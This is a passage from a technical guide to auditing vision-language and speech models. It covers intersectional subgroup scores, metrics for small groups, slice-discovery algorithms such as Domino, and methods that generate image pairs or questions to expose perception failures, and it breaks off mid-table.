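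LLaVA-1.5 is small and dated, and captions omit much of what a picture shows, so a low PMI is only a reason to test a combination. Training CLIP on the pasted images reduced the gap on new pasted images from 10 points to 1, but hardly changed it on the generated images. So a model that has improved on an auditor's test images may still have the original weakness. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) also found that training-data counts predict how CLIP handles new combinations of objects.

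### People in images

An intersectional audit scores a model on subgroups defined by combinations of personal attributes. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, scored commercial face-analysis software by skin type and gender together. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) credits that study with establishing the method.

Separate scores for gender and ethnicity can hide lower accuracy for a particular combination of the two. In results from Elobaid, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Its accuracy averaged 88.5% for women and 91.5% for men. Asian faces had the lowest average of any ethnicity, at 85.6%. But accuracy was 80.1% for Asian women, compared with 91.1% for Asian men and 94.5% for Black women.

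Skin tone needs particular care because the scales measure different things. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) says that the six-type Fitzpatrick scale was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, whereas the ten-tone Monk scale describes how it looks. A photograph may not be enough to place a person on either scale. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. A low score for dark tones could therefore be partly due to dim lighting. The auditor can check this by comparing scores across tones in photographs with similar lighting.

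### Speakers and voices

Audio models need the same treatment, and the evidence on speech is in some ways better because researchers can have different people read the same words. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers, five of them built on large language models. One of its datasets, Fair-Speech, contains about 26,000 recordings of US English speakers reading from a shared set of prompts. The measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

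All nine models made the most errors on Black speakers. The table shows three of them.

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR is the least fair of the three by the ratio, yet it makes the fewest errors on Black speakers. Wav2Vec2 has a lower ratio because it does badly for everyone. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as a relative measure. The size of the gap also depends on which groups are compared. Whisper-large-v3 looks almost even in the table, but its error rate for Asian speakers was 3.3%, less than a third of its rate for Black speakers.

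A newer or larger model can improve on average while getting worse for one subgroup. On Common Voice recordings, the overall error rate fell from 16.6% for Whisper-small to 12.6% for Whisper-medium and 11.0% for Whisper-large-v3. For Indian-accented speech, it fell from 17.6% to 13.2% across the first two models, then rose to 19.0% for the largest. Half of the largest model's errors on this accent were added words, often a repeated phrase.

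Such gaps persist after a model is compressed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) removed parts of speech models to reduce the computation they need, and found the highest error rates among Black speakers at every model size and level of pruning. The study also used Fair-Speech, so it is not independent evidence about speakers in general.

Other tests found smaller differences. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that most of the eight speech language models it tested performed consistently across demographic groups when transcribing speech or answering questions about it, although DeSTA2.5 did noticeably worse on accented audio. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, two of three models transcribed all six accents about equally well, but the voices were synthetic and may be easier to understand than real ones. Gaps between speakers are common but not universal,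 so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Which numbers to report

For each subgroup, an audit should give the accuracy, the number of questions and the gap to the rest of the test set. The rest is a better comparison than the overall score, which includes the subgroup itself and so understates the gap. The share of all failures is also useful, since it shows where an improvement would remove the most errors. These are the figures for GPT-6 Astra on four of the abilities in HumanSightBench, calculated from the published scores:

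| Ability | Questions | Score | All other questions | Gap | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 67.4% | −40 points | 10% |
| Text content recognition | 137 | 45.3% | 66.6% | −21 points | 8% |
| Character recognition | 484 | 53.9% | 68.0% | −14 points | 23% |
| Line tracing | 25 | 84.0% | 65.5% | +19 points | 0.4% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any subgroup. Here it is 27.5%, for counting, under the benchmark's own scoring rule, although character recognition accounts for more than twice as many failures. This metric is useful to a buyer who needs every subgroup to reach some minimum, because high scores on other subgroups cannot offset a low one.

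Its weakness is that small groups produce extreme scores by luck. Suppose a model has a 66% chance of answering each question correctly, so no subgroup is actually weak. If the test has 21 groups of ten questions each, the chance that at least one group scores 30% or less is still more than one in three. Three of the ability groups in HumanSightBench have only ten questions each, so one answer changes a group's score by ten points. An auditor should set a minimum group size in advance, give a confidence interval for each score, and list groups below the minimum as untested. Ginjala and colleagues used a minimum of 50 recordings.

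The number of recordings can be misleading if a few people supplied most of them. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that one model's errors peaked among speakers aged 45 to 59 in one dataset, but that group contained only five people, so the peak might reflect one unusual voice. Audits of speech or faces should therefore report the number of people in each group as well as the number of files.

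### Crossing attributes

Combining attributes can correct a misleading result. In Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v3 made more errors on native speakers of English (8.2%) than on native speakers of Mandarin (3.8%). Ginjala and colleagues attribute the gap to the native English speakers being disproportionately Black or Native American. Scoring first language within each ethnic group would test that explanation.

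Some failures appear only when conditions combine. When the researchers inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the ratio between Whisper-small's error rates on its worst and best accents rose from 3.2 to 15.0. The error rate for African accents roughly quadrupled, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Scoring accents only on clean recordings, or silence only across all speakers, would have understated the problem.

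The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Six attributes with four values each make 4⁶, or 4,096, cells. If the 2,876 questions of HumanSightBench were spread evenly over them, most cells would hold one question or none. Filling every cell with 100 questions would take 409,600. Real data are less evenly spread. *Envisage* (2026), a study of software that previews the results of cosmetic surgery, divided its test images by skin tone alone. A classifier assigned a tone to 65 of 91 cases. Five of the ten tones had no cases, and the other five had 35, 23, 4, 2 and 1.

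Crossing two attributes at a time is usually manageable. Six attributes form 15 pairs, each with 16 cells, and if 2,876 questions were spread evenly, each cell would have about 180. That still produces 240 scores, some of which will be low by chance. Three-way combinations are worth testing only when there is a specific reason to suspect one, such as a known weakness on dark images in a product that will photograph people at night.

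Generating the inputs avoids empty subgroups. Shamsaie and Modarressi used a speech synthesiser to produce 24 voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Each voice read the same 120 sentences in ten styles, for 28,800 recordings in total. Every subgroup therefore has the same number of recordings, and a difference between voices cannot come from the words. But a synthetic accent is an imitation, and the researchers warn that synthesis artefacts could affect the results.

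Crossing recorded attributes cannot reveal a subgroup defined by something nobody recorded. In Elobaid's tests, Gemma 3n transcribed 51.8% of English words correctly in one dataset, compared with 81.7% of Spanish words. The language labels showed that the model did worse on English, but not why. In 19.2% of the English recordings, the model wrote Russian, which Elobaid traces to the words "Saint Petersburg" in the Dostoevsky novel the speakers were reading aloud.

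## Finding subgroups nobody labelled

When no recorded attribute explains a model's errors, an auditor can use slice discovery algorithms, which look for groups of similar inputs on which the model often fails. The auditor doesn't have to define the groups in advance. Researchers developed nearly all of these algorithms for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, so an auditor has to adapt them for a VLM that writes free text.

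### The basic procedure

1. Turn each input into an embedding, so that similar inputs lie close together. The embeddings can come from the model under test or from a separate model.
2. Record next to each embedding whether the model got that input right.
3. Group inputs that have similar embeddings and a high error rate.
4. Describe in words what the members of each group have in common.
5. Look at the members, correct the description, and check how the model does on other inputs that fit it.

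Grouping can reveal patterns that reading the worst errors would miss. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) examined a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The reviews with the highest loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, were almost all mislabelled, such as complaints with four- or five-star ratings. But the first group their method found was reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. On photographs of faces, the method found side views, young children, and shadowed or partly hidden faces without using labels for pose, age or lighting.

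Step 5 matters because the algorithm looks for errors, so the error rate inside a group it finds usually overstates the failure. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If an algorithm returned only the other 10%, an auditor might conclude that the model always fails on such photographs.

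### Domino

Several later methods borrow from *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) or use it as a baseline. Domino starts with CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to embed images and text in the same space. The embedding of a dog photograph therefore lies near the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog". Domino can test closed models because it needs only the model's predictions, the correct labels and the CLIP embeddings.

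Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. It searches for the groups that make this quantity as large as possible:

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ [ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ ]

- *i* runs over the images and *j* over the groups.
- P(Sⱼ) is the share of all images that belong to group *j*.
- zᵢ is the embedding of image *i*. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is high when it lies near the centre of group *j*, and follows a normal distribution with its own centre and spread for each group.
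- yᵢ is the correct label for the image, and P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of group *j* with that label.
- ŷᵢ is the label the tested model predicted, and P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of group *j* for which it predicted that label.
- γ (gamma) sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.
- φ (phi) stands for everything the algorithm has to estimate, namely each group's share, centre, spread and proportions of labels and predictions.

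The fitting alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and using those estimates to update the groups. Images end up in the same group if they have similar CLIP embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction. This tends to keep missed cases separate from false alarms.

A γ above 1 favours groups with many errors over groups whose members look alike, and a γ below 1 does the reverse. Eyuboglu and colleagues use 10, and suggest lowering it if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the model doesn't underperform on them.

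The formula rewards groups of correct predictions as much as groups of errors. Domino therefore fits 25 groups and returns those where the labels and predictions differ most. To measure this, it takes the absolute difference, for each label, between the share of the group's images that have the label and the share for which the model predicted it, then adds up these differences.

### A worked example

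Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs of parcels into "damaged" and "intact". One photograph shows a damaged parcel wrapped in clear plastic film, and the classifier labels it intact. Domino has to assign this photograph to either group A (ordinary damaged parcels) or group B (damaged parcels in film).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all photographs | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fit to this photograph's embedding | 0.6 | 0.4 |
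| Share whose correct label is "damaged" | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Share predicted "intact" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product with γ = 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Product with γ = 1 | 0.0115 | 0.0154 |

With γ at 0, the errors don't count, and the photograph has a 14% chance of belonging to group B (0.02 / 0.14). With γ at 1, the chance rises to 57%. With γ at 10, group B is almost certain, because its eightfold advantage in the fourth row becomes 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

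That is less extreme than it seems, because a real embedding has many dimensions and the fit multiplies across them. Domino reduces large embeddings to 128 dimensions. If group A fitted the photograph 20% better in each one, its total advantage would be 1.2¹²⁸, or about 14 billion, which would outweigh even a γ of 10.

In group B, 48 of the 50 photographs show damaged parcels, but the classifier called only 10 of the 50 damaged. The group's score is |0.20 − 0.96| + |0.80 − 0.04|, or 1.52. Group A scores 0.12, so Domino ranks group B well above it. The score can miss failures because opposite errors cancel out. If half the parcels in a group were damaged and the classifier got every one wrong, the predicted and correct proportions would match and the score would be zero. Domino makes this less likely by starting each group with images that nearly all have the same correct label and the same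 prediction.

To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average for the group's most common label. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases using the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two embeddings and adds up the results.

Subtracting the average embedding of all damaged parcels from group B's average removes what the group shares with other damaged parcels. Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, group B averages (0.7, 0.6), and all damaged parcels average (0.7, 0.1). The phrase "a damaged parcel" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), and "plastic film" has (0.2, 0.9). Before the subtraction, "a damaged parcel" matches group B slightly better, with a dot product of 0.69 against 0.68 for "plastic film". After it, the group's embedding is (0, 0.5), and "plastic film" matches better, with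 0.45 against 0.05.

The auditor now looks through all 1,000 photographs for damaged parcels in film and finds 90. The classifier got 41 of them wrong, an error rate of 46%. The failure is real, but the rate is lower than in group B, where at least 38 of the 50 photographs (76%) were errors.

In tests on ordinary photographs where the researchers knew which subgroup was weak, Domino ranked that subgroup's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness, so its top phrase is only a suggestion for the auditor to check. When a model had learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as a background that usually accompanied one label, a much simpler method found the weak subgroup more often than Domino's mixture model. That method sorts the images by correct and predicted label, and an auditor should try it first.

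Other methods from the same period mainly differ in what they cluster. GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the tested model's own embeddings separately within each label. Spotlight, from d'Eon and colleagues, searches the model's final-layer embeddings for one continuous region with a high average loss. PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, reduces the model's embeddings to two dimensions and clusters them together with the model's confidence.

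### Scenes with many objects

A single embedding of a whole photograph doesn't work well for finding errors that affect only one object in it. An object detector, which draws boxes around the objects it finds, may find twelve cars in a street scene but miss another that is half hidden by a tree. Two newer methods for object detectors therefore examine each object separately.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) embeds both the box around each error and a region twice its size. In one example, a car detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider region showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar. VISLIX clusters the errors, then adds nearby correct detections to estimate how often the detector fails in each group. To explain an error, a language model generates questions about the image for a VLM to answer, over up to ten rounds, and summarises the answers. Users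 can correct these explanations, and they can type a description to test their own suspicions. The evidence for VISLIX is an expert study and three use cases, which give little indication of how many failures it would miss.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SliceLens*, start with possible descriptions instead of clusters. For a bicycle detector, the steps are:

1. A language model suggests likely difficulties from a short account of the task, such as "bicycle at night".
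2. A VLM describes objects in a sample of the images, and a language model turns recurring details into further suggestions, such as "bicycle obscured by a person".
3. A VLM checks each object against each suggestion and answers yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the match score.
4. The software keeps a suggestion only if the detector's error rate rises with the match score.

The match score comes from the raw scores, *z*, that the VLM gives to the two possible answers:

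match score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If "yes" has a raw score of 2 and "no" has 0, the match score is 0.88. In the bicycle example, the error rate rose with the match score for "obscured by a person" but fell for "at night", so the method rejected darkness as an explanation. This check is useful because a language model can always generate a plausible reason for failure.

The researchers tested the method on 21 types of detection failure that experts had defined from real errors. For each type, they took the closest group the method had found and counted how many of the ten objects that best matched that group belonged to the type. The average share, called precision at 10, was 0.73, compared with 0.31 for the better of two older methods.

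A revised version of the paper, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), renames the method and adds a stronger competitor. HiBug2, which tags each object and searches for combinations of tags linked to errors, scored 0.63, which cuts the method's lead from 0.42 to 0.10. The renamed method's results are also much easier to read, with 102 descriptions compared with HiBug2's 3,666. A language model judged 74% of its descriptions relevant to a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

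Most of the score came from the language model's general knowledge. Suggestions based on the task description alone scored 0.62, while those based on the images alone scored only 0.21. This may partly reflect the benchmark, since a language model is likely to guess failures that experts can recognise and name, and failures that nobody would think of are a harder test. In separate tests on outlining objects, the method found no matching group for surfboards on land, which the tested model missed because it associated them with water.

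### Grouping errors by concept

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the errors, using concepts people can read instead of ordinary embeddings. The method requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first estimates whether features such as "medium size" or "lake background" are present, then chooses a label from those estimates alone.

CB-SLICE changes each concept in turn to "present" or "absent" and measures how much the predicted label changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect on the predicted labels of misclassified images. It then clusters those images by the model's scores for these concepts, favouring groups in which the model gets the same concepts right and the same ones wrong. Finally, it describes each group by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

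The researchers compared it with Domino and other methods on four datasets with known weak subgroups. The table shows results for classifiers that learned concepts and labels together. "Top ten" is precision at 10, and "whole group" is the share of the matched group that belongs to the known subgroup.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole group | Domino, whole group |
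|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The ten examples Domino ranks highest in a group can fit a subgroup fairly well even when most of the group doesn't, so an auditor should also look at members chosen at random. The comparison somewhat favours CB-SLICE because that method groups only errors, while Domino also has to sort correct predictions.

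Its descriptions can show where a mistake began. In MNIST-Sum, one group contained images where the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and so gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, the model identified both digits as 1 but added them wrongly, because most pairs of 1s in its training data were red and these were not.

An error rate can't be calculated from a group of errors alone, because the group includes no correct predictions. One CB-SLICE group consisted of land birds that the model had classified as water birds, some of them photographed by a lake. Overall, the model classified about 80% of land birds near water correctly, so this group doesn't show that it generally fails on them. The concepts pointed to a narrower cause, a mistaken estimate of the bird's size.

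The method also needs a list of concepts that covers the failure. The bird dataset had 112 labelled features in addition to the background. An auditor cannot run the method directly on a commercial VLM, because the VLM doesn't reach its answers through a list of concepts.

### Adding a person to the search

A person can clarify a group's boundary by labelling a few well-chosen examples. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of examples that a person has marked as inside or outside a suspected group. An algorithm then repeatedly picks another example, usually the one it is least sure about, for the person to label. In their illustration, GPT-5 wrongly answers that Montreal is further north than London. The next example might be a question about whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south,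 which GPT-5 also gets wrong.

The experiments used online comments and a language model's internal embeddings of them. In the best result, the algorithm recognised members of one group with 85.8% accuracy after a person had labelled 250 of 12,504 comments, or 2%. Groups with a shared vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than comments that had drawn a particular reaction from readers. Accuracy can overstate performance here, because always answering "no" also scores well when a group is small. The method hasn't yet been tried on images. Because the auditor must start with a suspicion, it is best suited to finding more examples of a failure after the auditor has noticed a few.

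Slyman, Kahng and Lee, in *VLSlice*, let people explore images that have no labels at all. The tool tests CLIP itself, by comparing how well each image matches two captions. A user might choose "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO". If an image ranks above 40% of the others for the first caption and above 90% for the second, its change is 0.90 − 0.40, or 0.50. The tool then clusters images by a distance that combines appearance with this change:

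distance = 0.95 × visual difference + 0.05 × difference in change

The user picks interesting clusters and asks for similar ones, or for images that look similar but whose scores changed in the opposite direction. The second option helps prevent hasty conclusions. For example, a user who has collected pictures of people in glasses with high CEO scores may find that the people are all men, and that women in glasses have lower scores.

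In a study with 22 people, half used VLSlice and half used a plain sorted list. VLSlice users collected an average of 141 images in the CEO task, compared with 107 for list users, and 211 compared with 87 in a task about "nice" houses. Their collections were also more coherent, measured by how easily other people could spot an image that didn't belong. List users still rated the coherence of their own collections at 5.1 out of 7, close to VLSlice users' 5.6, so an auditor's confidence in a group is weak evidence that the group is coherent.

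### What changes when a model writes free text

None of these methods has published results on a VLM's written answers. Domino, GEORGE, PlaneSpot and CB-SLICE assume a classifier with a fixed list of labels. VISLIX assumes an object detector, and VLSlice assumes a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The SliceLens experiments cover only object detectors, image classifiers and a model that outlines objects. Spotlight is more flexible because it needs only a loss and a final-layer embedding for each input, but a company that sells access to a closed VLM may provide neither.

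The most obvious change is that someone has to decide whether each answer is right. "About a dozen", "12" and "twelve boxes" may all be correct, so auditors often use a judge model, a second AI model that compares each answer with a reference. The two label terms in Domino's formula can then become a single term for the judge's verdict:

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ [ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(eᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ ]

Here eᵢ is 1 if the judge marks answer *i* wrong and 0 if the judge marks it right. This is a possible adaptation that none of the papers above tests. It loses information, because overcounting and undercounting both become 1. Asking the judge to name the type of error would restore some of that information.

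Even a low error rate in the judge can distort the search. Suppose a VLM answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge catches all 50 errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers. The judge would mark about 98 answers wrong, and nearly half of those would be correct. If it tends to reject a particular kind of answer, such as numbers written as words, those answers may form a group caused by the judge's mistakes rather than the VLM's perception. The auditor should check a sample of the judge's verdicts before clustering and recheck every answer marked wrong in a suspicious group.

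A VLM's input includes the question as well as the image, so the model can be right and wrong about the same photograph. It may name the color of a forklift correctly but miscount the boxes behind it. Suppose an auditor asks five questions about each crowded photograph, and the model gets the counting question wrong 60% of the time and the rest right. Clustering by image alone gives these photographs an error rate of 12%, while clustering by image and question together can separate out the counting questions and show their 60% error rate.

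One way to cluster examples by both question and image is to join their embeddings. Giving the question embedding more weight produces groups with similar wording, while giving it less produces groups with similar scenery. A simpler option is to divide the questions by type, such as counting or reading text, and cluster the images within each type.

Work on language models offers ideas for the later steps. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a judge model receives a wrong answer along with a reference or several correct answers. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks which parts are missing or wrong, and sorts the errors into up to 25 named categories by default. These categories describe how the model failed, so an auditor who finds one such as "undercounts objects" still has to work out which images cause it.

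*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares several ways to describe a pattern of failures. One gives GPT-4o all the errors and asks what they share. Another also gives it the correct cases and asks how the two differ, and a third clusters the inputs before describing each group. The correct cases are worth including in an audit. If most photographs in a test set were taken indoors, most errors will involve indoor photographs, even if the setting has nothing to do with the failures.

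*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. This organised failures better than grouping by the tasks' wording in results from 18 language models on 1,253 difficult tasks. The 25 groups were weakly separated, at 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a repeat of the analysis scored higher than all 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. An auditor could try the same method with several VLMs, although the method would need testing on images.

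### When the embedding misses the difference

If an embedding model gives two kinds of image nearly the same embeddings, clustering those embeddings cannot separate them. In the earlier benchmark of 1,000 questions, the model got 50 wrong, including 18 of the 30 about crowded photographs. If the embeddings captured the type of scene but not the number of objects, the crowded photographs would be scattered among groups such as kitchens, streets and shops. With the crowded photographs and the errors spread evenly across 25 groups of 40 questions, each group would have about one crowded photograph and two errors. Every group would then have the same 5% error rate, and the search would find nothing.

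Giving the errors more weight doesn't solve this. The algorithm could group the 50 wrong answers together, but it couldn't separate the 18 crowded photographs from the other 32.

The problem is worse when the embedding model and the tested model share a weakness. If a VLM miscounts because its image encoder, often CLIP, doesn't represent number well, clustering with that encoder will probably miss the failure. Researchers have found pairs of visibly different photographs with nearly identical CLIP embeddings. Slyman and colleagues point out that a model that can't count would also fail to gather photographs of two people for a user to examine, and they advise against using their tool to argue that a bias is absent.

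Changing the embedding can make a large difference. GEORGE groups the training images and uses the groups to improve the model on its weakest subgroup. On CelebA, its result was well below what the true subgroup labels achieved when it used the model's own embeddings, but nearly matched them when it used embeddings from a separate model, BiT. Eyuboglu and colleagues similarly found that CLIP and BiT embeddings beat the tested classifier's own by nearly 15 points on ordinary photographs. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading clue, probably because its own embeddings then had to represent that clue. They also warn that CLIP is likely to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly.

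A VLM that looks at each image again can pick up details that a stored embedding lacks, but it takes longer. In the SliceLens tests on one dataset, matching images to descriptions with SigLIP embeddings gave a precision at 10 of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.71 for GPT-4o. SigLIP took 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images, excluding the time to create the embeddings, while Qwen took 10 seconds and GPT-4o took 5 minutes. The VLMs can still share the tested model's weaknesses, as a tagger can.

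An auditor can test whether an embedding captures a property, such as crowding, before relying on it. For example, they could take 100 crowded and 100 uncrowded photographs of similar scenes, train a simple classifier on half of the embeddings, and test it on the rest. If the classifier is right only about half the time, the search is unlikely to find a weakness on crowded photographs. A high score doesn't guarantee success, because clustering may still group the photographs by larger differences, such as indoors versus outdoors. In that case, the auditor can add the object count to each embedding, with enough weight to affect the groups.

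This only works for differences the auditor has thought of. Repeating the search with embeddings from an unrelated model helps find others, as does reading a random sample of the errors outside the suspicious groups.

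## Generating questions and image pairs that expose failures

Slice discovery can only find failures on inputs that an auditor has already collected. To look for other failures, an auditor can create new tests, for example by finding pairs of images that a model is likely to confuse or by training a second model to generate questions that the first gets wrong.

### Erroneous agreement

If a model treats two inputs with different meanings as the same, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, call this erroneous agreement. By searching for it, they can find failures without knowing the correct output for either input.

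Their system, MultiMon, tests the part of CLIP that embeds text, which many image generators used to interpret prompts.

1. Software compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings, provided that a separate text model embeds the two sentences differently. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".
2. A language model reads the pairs and names the general types of failure they illustrate.
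3. A language model writes new pairs for each type, and the software checks whether CLIP also gives these similar embeddings.

GPT-4 named 14 types of failure, including ignoring negation, numbers, spatial relations and words such as "few" and "many". Claude v1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. For 12 of the 14 types, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88. When the researchers asked the language models for likely failures without showing them any pairs, they got only 2 of the 14, so most of the list came from the pairs rather than from what the models already knew about CLIP.

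Similar embeddings don't prove that the final output is wrong, so two of the researchers also inspected pictures from four image generators. They labelled the pictures for 100 MultiMon pairs and 100 comparison pairs without knowing which were which. The comparison pairs came from the same procedure, but starting with random captions. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the MultiMon pairs and 20% of the comparison pairs. These errors are failures to draw what a sentence describes, so they are only indirect evidence about how VLMs read images.

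### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong and different co-authors applied the idea to images in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). They searched two large image collections for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 (the maximum is 1) but a similarity below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They call these CLIP-blind pairs.

The researchers looked for a visible difference in each pair and wrote questions about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people.

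A model that can't tell the two dogs apart will probably say "left" both times, and be right about one and wrong about the other. It would get 50% of the individual questions right but 0% of the pairs, so a score below the 25% expected from random guessing doesn't mean that a model is worse at seeing than a random guesser. The original LLaVA scored about 6%, which suggests that it often gave the same answer to both images.

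GPT-4 sorted the differences into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relations
- color and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

The researchers then tested ten CLIP-type encoders on 15 pairs for each pattern. Larger encoders and more training data helped only with color and appearance, and with state and condition. The best score on orientation was 26.7%.

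LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. That is weak evidence that CLIP causes their errors, because with only nine patterns a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. When the researchers gave LLaVA a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and it followed instructions as well as before. For LLaVA-1.5, the score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%.

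Recent models do much better. GPT-5 has the top MMVP score, 86.33%, in Wizwand's *vision understanding*, a list of benchmark results. This equals 259 of the 300 questions but doesn't match any whole number of pairs, so it is probably accuracy per question and not comparable with the 2024 scores. With 41 questions wrong, GPT-5's score by pairs would be between 72.7%, if every error was in a different pair, and 86%, if all but one of the errors came two to a pair. Even the lower figure is about three times LLaVA-1.5's score. Part of the rise could come from training on the questions, which have been public since January 2024.

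An auditor is therefore better off making new pairs than reusing MMVP. *MVI-Bench* (2025) takes a related approach, comparing accuracy on normal and misleading images. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy across the six categories fell from 84% on normal images to 63% on misleading ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 73% to 42%.

### Training a model to ask difficult questions

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, automate the writing of questions as well. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many outputs and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. The method involves three VLMs:

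- **The questioner** looks at an image and writes questions about it, two per image in the main experiment. It is the only model that changes during training.
- **The target** is the model under test, and answers the questions.
- **The judge** sees the image, the question and the answer. It decides whether the question is valid and whether the answer is right. A valid question is grammatical, stands alone, requires the image and has one clear answer.

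The questioner's reward for a question is:

R = a × (M + W) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

- V is 1 if the judge considers the question valid, and 0 if not.
- C is 1 if the judge marks the target's answer right, and 0 if wrong.
- M measures whether the question's meaning is new. It is 1 minus the similarity between the question's embedding and that of the closest earlier question about the same image that the target got wrong.
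- W measures whether the wording is new. It is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions, across all images, that begin with the same two words.
- a and b set the size of the reward and of the penalty for invalid questions.

Suppose a and b are both 1, and the questioner writes a valid question beginning with "How many". The closest earlier failure has a similarity of 0.7, so M is 0.3. Nine stored questions begin the same way, so W is 0.1. The reward is 0.4 if the target answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. An invalid question would get −1. Once 999 stored questions begin with "How many", W falls to 0.001, so another such question earns almost nothing for its wording.

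At each step, the questioner writes several alternative sets of questions. Training makes the sets with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It also penalizes the questioner for moving too far from its original behavior.

The last stage turns thousands of questions into a list of weaknesses. A VLM identifies the basic skills needed to answer each valid question about its image. Software merges near-duplicate skills and clusters those from all the compared methods together. A language model labels each cluster, then groups the labelled skills into broader categories. Because the questions include ones the target model answered correctly, the researchers can calculate a failure rate for each skill.

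### What the questioner found

The researchers used 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The target models were small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table shows results with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the questions and answers to produce these scores.

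| Method | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrong | Variety of opening words | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 83.7% | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| Trained on questions from existing benchmarks | 83.9% | 37.0% | 0.23 | 99 |
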